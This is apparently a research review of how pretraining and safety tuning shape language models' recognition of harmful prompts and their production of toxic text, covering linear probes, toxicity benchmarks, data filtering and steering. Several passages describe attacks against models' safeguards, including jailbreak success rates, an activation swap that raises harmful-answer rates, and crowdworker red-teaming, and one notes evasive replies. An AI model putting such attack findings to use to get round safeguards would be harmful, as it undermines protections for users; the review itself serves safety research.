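If five refusal words were among the top five guesses for every harmful prompt, $C_l$ would be 1. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 0.81, and 1% of attacks designed to get round its safeguards succeeded. Vicuna-7B averaged 0.25, and 65% of attacks succeeded. Across seven tuned models, the correlation between consistency and attack success was −0.81. This is suggestive, but the sample is small and covers three developers' families and one derivative.

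An intervention gives better evidence that the middle layers matter. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last token's state at one middle layer with a state from harmless requests, only while the model chose the first word of its answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but was only 1.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat after the change. Tuning therefore seems to link something in the early layers to the wording of a refusal. The experiment doesn't show whether that something is a concept of harm or a cruder signal.

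### The case against probes

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes detect surface patterns in a prompt's wording rather than its harmfulness. They trained linear probes on seven tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and got the usual accuracy of more than 98% on prompts from the same datasets as the training examples. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences and doesn't use hidden states, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, mostly above 95%.

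They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The probes in the table were trained on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval. Dolly also contains harmless instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts. Each figure is the share of prompts that the probe classified as harmful, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

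| Tuned model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

A badly placed cut-off can partly explain the low accuracy on a purely harmful dataset for four of the models, whose probes flagged harmful prompts roughly two to three times as often as harmless ones. It doesn't easily explain the results for the other three, whose probes flagged harmful prompts about as often as harmless ones, or less often. Sentence form may be part of the reason. Alpaca consists of instructions, and AdvBench's harmful prompts are also largely instructions ("Write a guide..."), so a probe that had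 learned to associate instructions with harmlessness would miss many of them.

Wang and colleagues tested this sort of explanation. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes for three tuned models misclassified 63–92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites to remove the original instruction pattern, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless XSTest questions, such as the one about killing a Python process.

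These results show convincingly that the probes relied on phrasing and trigger words, but the hidden states may still contain a better signal of harm. A probe could separate the two classes in the training data by phrasing alone, so it didn't have to detect harm. Wang and colleagues found that, when asked directly, three of the tuned models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset, and they blame the probes rather than the models' understanding.

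The rewriting tests covered only tuned models, so applying their results to base models is an extrapolation. But the failure on unseen data also appeared in the base models Wang and colleagues tried. With the same training data as in the table, probes for the base versions of Gemma-3 4B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B scored at least 99.2% on familiar data. On AdvBench, they scored 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7%, compared with 34.2%, 41.7% and 43.4% for the tuned versions. This suggests a less favorable explanation for the nearly equal results Zhou and colleagues found before and after tuning. The probes may have relied mostly on the words of a prompt, which tuning doesn't change.

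More varied training data seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on 12 of 13 benchmarks at a time and measured AUC on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on HarmBench was 0.81, and it rose to 0.91 when an instruction to classify the message followed the prompt. Across the benchmarks, an instruction to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as one naming "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Scores also depend on the benchmark. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes for a Llama-3.1-8B model had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others.

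### Base models on a harder test

Most of these studies used prompts whose wording reveals whether they are harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, where harmless and harmful questions share alarming words. He probed four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and three from the Qwen2.5 series. He divided the questions into eight groups, each with a type of harmless question and its harmful counterpart, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. For example, a probe tested on "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" had been trained only on other types of question.

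The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, the best evidence so far that base models' hidden states contain more information about harm than a list of suspicious words would. On a second collection of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the 1,319 prompts in that collection that sound harmful but are not. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to how harmful a prompt sounds.

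The text-only classifier may also be too weak a baseline. It learned from at most 450 questions, with no prior knowledge of what any word means. A base model's hidden states reflect the meanings of words it has seen millions of times, so a probe trained on questions about stabbing could generalise to strangling because the words are related. The probe could do this without detecting who is being hurt or whether the question is about a computer program.

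Tsatsos then applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models developed from that base, the developer's own tuned version and one trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. After a turn of angle $\theta$, a fixed probe still captures a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation along that direction, which is 82% even at 35°. AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. What the probes detected was present before tuning and largely survived it. This is one researcher's result on four models, so it needs replication.

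### Moral foundations in seven base models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* avoids the problem of matching sources in another way. It covers seven base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers calculated a direction from about 200 short scenarios, by subtracting the average hidden state of the contrasting scenarios from that of the scenarios involving the concern. They then tested the direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled, where a cue found only in the style of the scenarios would be of little use.

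All 35 combinations of model and concern passed the test for separability, but the threshold was low. The researchers report AUCs above 0.55, so in the weakest cases a post expressing the concern scored higher than a comparison post only slightly more than half the time. The gap between the two sets of scores, relative to their spread, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, which would correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.55 to 0.69 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer gave the largest gap for each combination.

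Tuning changed these directions without a consistent pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap for care grew by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gaps for all five concerns shrank. Tuning did make the Llama models more consistent from layer to layer. Moral posts should score above the control posts, but in the 8B base model they scored below them in 33% of layers. After tuning, this fell to 4%.

The study also tested the effect of adding a direction to a model's hidden states while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations across the base and tuned models, this shifted the answers towards the moral concern linked to that direction, in close proportion to the amount added. So the directions can affect what a model writes. However, the Reddit labels record which moral concern a post expresses, not whether the post is harmful. A complaint about cruelty and a cruel remark can both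 be about care, and a filter would have to tell them apart.

### Experiments that would settle it

A good test would start with prompts that are nearly identical except that some are harmful. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) plotted such pairs at one layer in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*. The harmful and harmless prompts were mixed together in two base models and separate in the tuned versions. But reducing several thousand dimensions to a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a probe would find. The plots by Zhou and colleagues also failed to separate harmful and harmless prompts well in base models, while their probes distinguished them with little difficulty in the same models. A more informative test would train probes on matched pairs from one source, in both base and tuned models, and test them on topics left out of training.

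Some pairs should share their vocabulary as well as their phrasing, because otherwise the probe could rely on single words such as "bomb". "My neighbour wants to poison my dog. How do I stop him?" has almost the same words as "My neighbour wants to stop me. How do I poison his dog?", but only the second asks for help with a crime. The probe's baselines should include a classifier that is given the average of the model's own word embeddings, which contain information about meaning but not word order. If the probe did no better than this baseline in base models but clearly better in tuned ones, tuning would account for most of the ability to recognise harm in context.

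Another useful comparison is a network of the same design with random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the words in the prompt, so a probe may still score well on them. Only the trained network's improvement over that score would be due to training. Repeating the measurement on checkpoints saved during pretraining would show when the improvement appears.

Testing an English-trained probe in another language, such as Swahili, is a further check because the probe can't rely on English spellings. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts in two tuned models and tested them on other languages. When the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, the probes did worse in languages with less training text. The same test on base models would show whether this weakness existed before tuning.

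Finally, researchers could remove the probe's direction from a base model's hidden states and measure how its predictions change. If pretraining teaches the model to recognize harmful content because this helps it predict text such as a moderator's warning after an abusive comment, removing the direction should make it worse at predicting the warning and leave its predictions after a harmless comment mostly unchanged. If neither changed, the probe would have found a difference that the base model doesn't use to predict the warning.

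## What base models write when nothing steers them

A base model that can distinguish abuse from banter can use that ability to predict either a moderator's warning or the next insult. Pretraining rewards both predictions in the same way, so a model may become very good at recognising harmful text without becoming less likely to write it.

### The imitation argument

Consider a point where the training text continues in different ways, and let $q(w)$ be the share of cases in which continuation $w$ follows. If the model gives $w$ a probability of $p(w)$, its average loss at that point is

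$$-\sum_w q(w)\log p(w) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the training text. It measures how unpredictable the text is at that point, and the model can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual shares, and it is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts insults exactly as often as people wrote them in the same situation.

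Suppose 70% of the replies to an insult on some forum are insults, and the rest are civil. A model that gives an insulting reply a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A politer model that gives it 10% has a loss of 1.64, and further training would push that probability towards 70%.

Learning to recognize hostile text makes the problem worse, because the model then becomes more abusive in hostile contexts. Suppose only 5% of comments across all forums are insults. A model that couldn't distinguish hostile threads from friendly ones could do no better than to predict a 5% chance of an insult everywhere. A model that can distinguish them lowers its loss by predicting, say, a 70% chance in a hostile thread and a very low one in a friendly thread.

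*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay on what kind of thing a text predictor like GPT-3 is, gives the best-known general version of this argument. According to the essay, a base model has no fixed character. It imitates whatever sort of writer the text so far suggests, and can switch to another in the next paragraph. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims, and with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. Making the model better at prediction doesn't favour kinder agents, because it also has to predict the less kind ones in its training text.

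janus also points out that the model doesn't generate passages of its own during pretraining. It only predicts text that already exists. So there is no step at which the model writes something harmful and incurs a penalty for it, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback consists largely of such steps.

The argument describes an ideal predictor, and real models fall short of that. It also predicts only that a model's text will resemble its training text, not that the text will be harmful. Most web pages contain no abuse, so most of what a base model writes without a prompt should contain none either. If the training text includes an assistant that declines to help with burglaries, a model that imitates it well will also decline when the prompt looks like a conversation with that assistant. But the argument does rule out a general tendency to stay civil where the people in the training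 text didn't.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

Wentworth (2020) is more hopeful about what models can learn from prediction. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth discusses whether ordinary deep learning might produce AI systems with human values even if nobody finds a special method for it.

Wentworth observes that any sufficiently good model of the world must contain human values somewhere, because values affect what people do. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain them, though nobody would know where to look. Real neural networks can't track every molecule, so they need summaries that keep the information relevant to distant things and drop the rest. "Tree" is such a summary, and researchers have found networks in which a single neuron or direction responds to trees, although nobody designed it to. Wentworth thinks human values may work similarly and gives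 a probability of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple internal representation of them. The moral directions that later studies found in base models fit this guess, but a direction that separates posts about cruelty from other posts captures far less than human values as a whole.

Even if the guess is right, it concerns only what the model represents. Wentworth says the hard part is "pointing to" the values, which means finding the representation and making the system's behaviour depend on it. The essay leaves this to a second stage of training on data about what people want. The pretrained network would already represent human values, so using that representation might be the easiest way to do well on this data. But the data is only a proxy for what people value. It has to be good enough to single out the representation, yet too noisy for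 the system to learn the quirks of how people collected it, and Wentworth concedes that no data may meet both conditions. Wentworth gives the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first succeeds, and the whole path about 10%.

*Alignment By Default* and *Simulators* are consistent about pretraining alone. In both essays, a pretrained model may represent a value very accurately and still write whatever the context makes likely. GPT2-XL did roughly this in experiments by Schick and colleagues, recognising toxic text fairly well but still writing plenty of it.

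A little tuning may not be enough to close the gap. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, describes what hired testers saw in successive versions of the chat model. The earliest versions often gave unsafe answers without comment. Slightly later versions still discussed the unsafe subject, but first noted that it was inappropriate to discuss. Meta says the latest versions no longer did this.

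### Toxic text from ordinary prompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often pretrained models write toxic text. The models were GPT-1, which learned from books; the smallest GPT-2; the largest GPT-3; and CTRL, which takes a label for the kind of text to write and was tested separately with a web label and a Wikipedia label. A text counted as toxic if Perspective API scored it 0.5 or higher.

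In the first test, the models wrote without a prompt. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25. In a batch of 100, the highest toxicity score averaged 0.65. All five models could be expected to produce a toxic text within 100 attempts, and most could be expected to produce one scoring above 0.9 within 1,000. Toxic text was thus uncommon but likely to appear in a large enough sample, as one would expect from a model trained on web text.

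For the second test, Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each in half. The models received the first half and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The other models did so for 82–90% of the toxic prompts and 44–60% of the non-toxic ones.

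The 50% sounds worse than it is because it is the chance of at least one toxic text in 25. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a rate of only 2.7% per text would produce it. Prompts differ in risk, so the true rate must be higher. The measure is also very sensitive to false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts, a model that wrote only harmless texts would still score 40%. Three of the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's texts and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. They also warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is in African American English.

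The non-toxic prompts weren't a sample of ordinary sentences either. To get enough toxic material, the researchers took equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the first halves, which served as prompts, were. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore be the beginnings of toxic sentences, and a good predictor might anticipate the toxic endings. Some innocent-looking prompts that led all five models to produce highly toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

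This way of choosing sentences also explains why toxic first halves tended to be followed by slightly less toxic second halves in the human-written originals (a correlation of −0.08). If a sentence was collected because it is toxic somewhere, and its first half is clean, then its second half is probably the toxic part. The correlation therefore doesn't show how people usually continue a hostile sentence, so the models may still have been imitating people when they wrote more toxic text after toxic prompts.

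Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 is more informative than the absolute figures. The smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance at recognising toxicity in the test by Schick and colleagues, and larger models generally do much better at such tests. Yet GPT-3, over a thousand times larger, wrote toxic text about as often, so any improvement in recognising toxicity that came with its size didn't make its continuations less toxic.

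The second comes closest to a direct test of the imitation argument. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic documents, using the same kind of training for both. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts is toxic.

| GPT-2 | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | 9% | 59% | 23% |
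| Further training on toxic documents | 93% | 96% | 77% |

Training with the same objective made the model much less toxic or much more toxic, depending on the documents. Some of the difference may reflect biases in Perspective, which was used to help choose the documents and to score the results, but those biases could hardly explain a change from 9% to 93%. Even after training on clean documents, GPT-2 wrote something toxic for 59% of toxic prompts. The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tried is failsafe.

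### Asking GPT-3 to be respectful

Ouyang and colleagues used 5,000 of the same prompts to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its tuned version. Each model continued the prompts first with no instruction, then with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and finally with one to be biased and offensive. The scores are average Perspective ratings for the largest models.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
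|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, training InstructGPT on human feedback made no difference to toxicity. Labellers who read the models' continuations of 1,729 prompts also found no difference. Tuning therefore doesn't always add a filter. This makes sense given that the labellers who trained InstructGPT had put helpfulness first, since a rude continuation may be the most helpful one when the task is to continue a rude sentence.

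Tuning did change how the models responded to instructions. Asking for respectful text left GPT-3's score unchanged and lowered InstructGPT's by 0.038. Asking for offensive text raised both scores, but InstructGPT's rose three times as much. As far as this test shows, feedback taught the model to follow both kinds of instruction. A different prompt might still have lowered GPT-3's score, since the request for respect was a single sentence and base models often respond better to examples.

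The models always chose the most likely next token instead of drawing at random from their predictions, which probably hides some of GPT-3's behaviour. A model that gives an insult a 40% chance and a civil word 60% would never write the insult. The scores therefore describe only each model's most likely continuation, and GPT-3's full range of output may be more or less toxic.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

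Meta's comparison has a much clearer result. *Llama 2* reports scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language and hate speech about different groups of people, for Meta's models and two other families, Falcon and MPT. Each score is the percentage of texts that an automatic metric counted as toxic.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 14.53% | 7.89% |
| MPT 7B | 22.32% | 16.33% |
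| Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% |

All four sizes of Llama 2 wrote toxic text in more than a fifth of cases after pretraining and almost never after tuning. Meta had tuned the chat models with demonstrations of safe answers and a separate reward model for safety. Tuning MPT lowered its rate by only six percentage points. The effect of tuning on toxic text therefore depends on what the company trained for, and the results for InstructGPT and Llama 2 are compatible because the two companies trained for different things.

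Larger base models did no better here either. The first Llama series' rate of hate speech stayed between 21.77% and 23.08% from 7 to 65 billion parameters. On another test, TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 27% to 49% over the same range. The larger models evidently learned more about the world from pretraining, but they didn't learn to write less hate speech.

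Meta deliberately left toxic material in Llama 2's training text. There was apparently little of it, since a classifier gave only about 0.2% of English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. The model could still write toxic text a fifth of the time for two reasons. First, Meta scored each line and averaged the scores for each document, so a long page with a few vicious comments would count as clean. Second, a hate speech test has the model continue text of a kind in which hate speech is more common than in a random sample, so a model that predicts text well will write it more often.

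Llama 2's chat models scored 0.00% on a toxicity metric, but human raters still found some violations in the models' answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The metric would not pick up violations such as unqualified advice without a disclaimer.

### When people try to provoke a model

All of these tests use fixed prompts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had people do the provoking. At Anthropic, they recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly in conversation. The workers didn't know which of four types of model they were talking to, and each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

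- The *plain* model was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply as an assistant.
- The *prompted* model had 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- With *rejection sampling*, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a preference model trained on human choices ranked them, and the worker saw the two least harmful.
- The last type started from the prompted model and went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the same preference model providing the reward.

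After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the worst score in each conversation.

The workers' ratings showed no discernible difference between the plain and the prompted models. The harmlessness scores also differed little, and at 52 billion parameters the plain model scored as slightly less harmful. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxicity in their earlier work, especially in large models. They suggest that fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person who can react to each reply. If so, a good score on RealToxicityPrompts is a poor guide to how a base model would hold up against someone determined to provoke it.

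The model that used rejection sampling was the hardest to provoke, though the researchers thought this was partly because its replies tended to be evasive. Rejection sampling doesn't change the language model's weights. The prompted model wrote all 16 replies, so it could often produce an acceptable one, but a network trained on human judgements had to pick it out.

Measured by harmlessness scores, the models trained with reinforcement learning were the only ones that became harder to attack as they grew. This result is often cited, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The scores aren't neutral evidence because the reinforcement learning trained these models to maximise them, and a larger model may simply be better at getting high scores from the preference model. The workers' ratings have a weakness too, since reviewers who reread 1,000 of the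 conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded (Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 for a simple yes or no).

Pretraining alone did not make the plain models more resistant from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. I would put the most weight on this result, which appears in both measures.

### When incoherence looks like restraint

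A model can also appear safe because it is bad at answering requests. Its harmfulness rate is roughly the share of harmful requests it tries to answer multiplied by the share of those attempts that are coherent enough for a judge to call harmful. Suppose a weak base model attempts 40% of harmful requests and half of its attempts are coherent. Its harmfulness rate is 20%. A stronger model, pretrained on more text, attempts 90%, and 90% of those attempts are coherent, for a rate of 81%. Neither model refused any requests, so the higher rate doesn't show that the extra pretraining removed a safeguard.

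Instruction tuning can raise both shares at once, as it did with the question about shoplifting. GPT-3 responded with more questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. This problem affects toxicity scores less because insults take hardly any skill to write, and even the smallest GPT-2 could produce plenty of them.

Saying little has a similar effect. In Meta's human evaluation, Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave unsafe answers at similar rates, but Falcon's average rating for safety and helpfulness was much lower (3.88 out of 5, against 4.45). Its answers were typically one or two sentences long, and the raters marked many of them as safe but unhelpful. In longer conversations Falcon did much worse. Of the models Ouyang and colleagues tested, the one trained only on demonstrations wrote the least toxic text, but its continuations also fit the prompts least well, and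 labellers liked them least. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate text.

As a control, researchers could give the same base model harmless requests in the same format to measure how often it can answer at all. Answering only 20% of harmful questions indicates some restraint if the model answers 90% of harmless ones, but a general inability to answer if it also manages only 20% of those.

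### Newer base models

Much of this evidence is old for the field. Recent work often covers many models at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pretraining from that of tuning. For example, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the language models it tested, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* is better suited to the question because it includes paired base and tuned models.

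The newer base model Olmo-3-7B refused some direct requests, but most of the answers it did give counted as harmful. GPT-2 had little opportunity to learn to refuse from the web pages of its time. The imitation argument can explain both the harmful answers and the refusals. A model that matches its training text will continue an insult with an insult, and it will continue some requests with a refusal once that text contains enough conversations in which an assistant refuses.

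## What a model loses when harmful text is removed from its training data

Deleting abuse from the training data may make a base model less likely to write it. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on clean documents made GPT-2 less toxic. But a model that has read very little abuse may also be worse at recognising it.

A base model can fail to produce a harmful text through discernment, meaning that it distinguishes harmful text from harmless text and acts on the difference, or through ignorance, meaning that its training data contained too little about the subject for it to write the text. A model trained without any text about nerve agents can't give instructions for making one, but it isn't filtering anything. If a user pasted the instructions into the prompt and asked about the next step, the model would have no basis for treating the question differently from one about baking.

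### Removing the most toxic documents, or the least

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on differently filtered versions of two text collections. C4 is a 2019 snapshot of the web, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code and medical papers. Perspective API gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and one filter removed every document that scored above a cut-off. An inverse filter removed the lowest-scoring documents instead, which made the remaining text more toxic on average.

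The table shows the results for C4. Each figure is the average percentage change from the model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
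| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Heavier filtering made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on unrelated subjects. A cut-off of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about a third, but reduced performance at identifying toxicity by less than 2%. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter, so differences of a few tenths could be due to chance.

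Most of the larger loss at the 0.3 cut-off came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. The score on its fourth and last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the ToxiGen score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the Pile, however, the same cut-off lowered the DynaHate score by only 2.8 points.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples from each test before scoring it, so these identification scores measure how well pretraining prepares a model to learn from labels, not what it recognises after pretraining alone. The labels may have made up for part of what the filter removed. Asking the untuned models directly, as Schick and colleagues did with GPT-2, might have revealed a larger gap. As in the GPT-2 experiment, Perspective was used for both filtering and scoring, so the fall in toxic generation may be somewhat exaggerated.

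Filtering also leaves less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues accept that this may explain the lower question-answering scores. Their other experiments on the Pile provide a rough control for toxicity identification. Removing all code and mathematics, 19% of the data, raised identification scores by 0.2%. Removing the same share by toxicity score lowered them by 1.6%, and removing only the books, 7% of the data, lowered them by 1.3%. Books had the most toxic language of any source, although they also scored highly for quality. The kind of text removed therefore seems to matter more than the amount, although code was unlikely to teach a model much about insults anyway.

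*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of small models, includes a stricter control. Deleting every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the corpus, made a model less biased but slightly worse at general tasks. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt general performance as much without reducing bias as much. In that experiment, removing toxicity lowered bias, and the drop in general performance came from having less text.

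### Adding 4chan to clean web text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. The researchers pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They trained further versions from scratch with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive content, making up 5% to 25% of the data. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so no version lost any clean text. They trained two models on each mixture.

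Adding more 4chan text to the training data made the base models more toxic, up to a share of 20%, as the imitation argument predicts. The researchers then tried to reduce the toxicity by steering. They trained probes to find directions for toxicity in the model's attention heads, the separate units in each layer's attention step. While the model generated text, they shifted the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity by a small, medium or large amount.

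The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering makes the model worse at predicting text in general.

| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
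| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one. The 4chan model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts is much smaller after accounting for how much steering harms prediction. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88) and similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3). The probes whose accuracy the paper reports were trained on ToxiGen texts, which may partly explain why the method did better on that test.

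The benefit of toxic training text peaked at a 10% share. With larger shares, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model. The researchers advise developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

Two other methods gave similar results. One was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. After instruction tuning and this further training, the 10% model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model 29.7. With instruction tuning alone, the difference was small (25.8 against 28.0). The other method was to ask for respectful and unbiased text in the prompt. The 10% model was the more toxic of the two without this request, but the request lowered its score from 46.1 to 24.8 and left the clean model's at about 31. The prompting result is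 more relevant here because it shows that the 10% model had learned something a plain request could bring out, without labels or changes to its weights.

### Why toxic text might help

The researchers' explanation starts from the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its hidden states, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

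$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving a hidden state 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units away from informal speech, and the model would sound stiffer. With an overlap of 0.1, the same move would shift it only 1 unit away from informal speech. Steering is therefore more precise when the toxicity direction is less entangled with other directions.

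The researchers tested whether rare concepts are more entangled by training a tiny network to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in much the same direction as unrelated concepts.

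The evidence for Olmo-1B itself is less direct. Probes on its attention heads were more accurate when 25% of the training data was 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average. More heads had very accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the heads with the best probes.

The tiny network also had much less room than a real one. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

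$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}},$$

which is 0.43 for 12 features in 4 dimensions. For the 1,024 dimensions that the paper gives for Olmo-1B, this minimum is never more than about 0.03, however many features there are. Actual overlaps may be far above the minimum, but lack of space alone doesn't force a model of that size to mix up toxicity with something else. The explanation is plausible, and the steering results don't depend on it.

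### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build open-weight models that would lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons even after someone retrained them. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

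The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they rated each answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had.

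The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' memory but hadn't taught them to treat those facts differently when a user supplied them. Filtering can still be useful, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't be tricked into revealing it.

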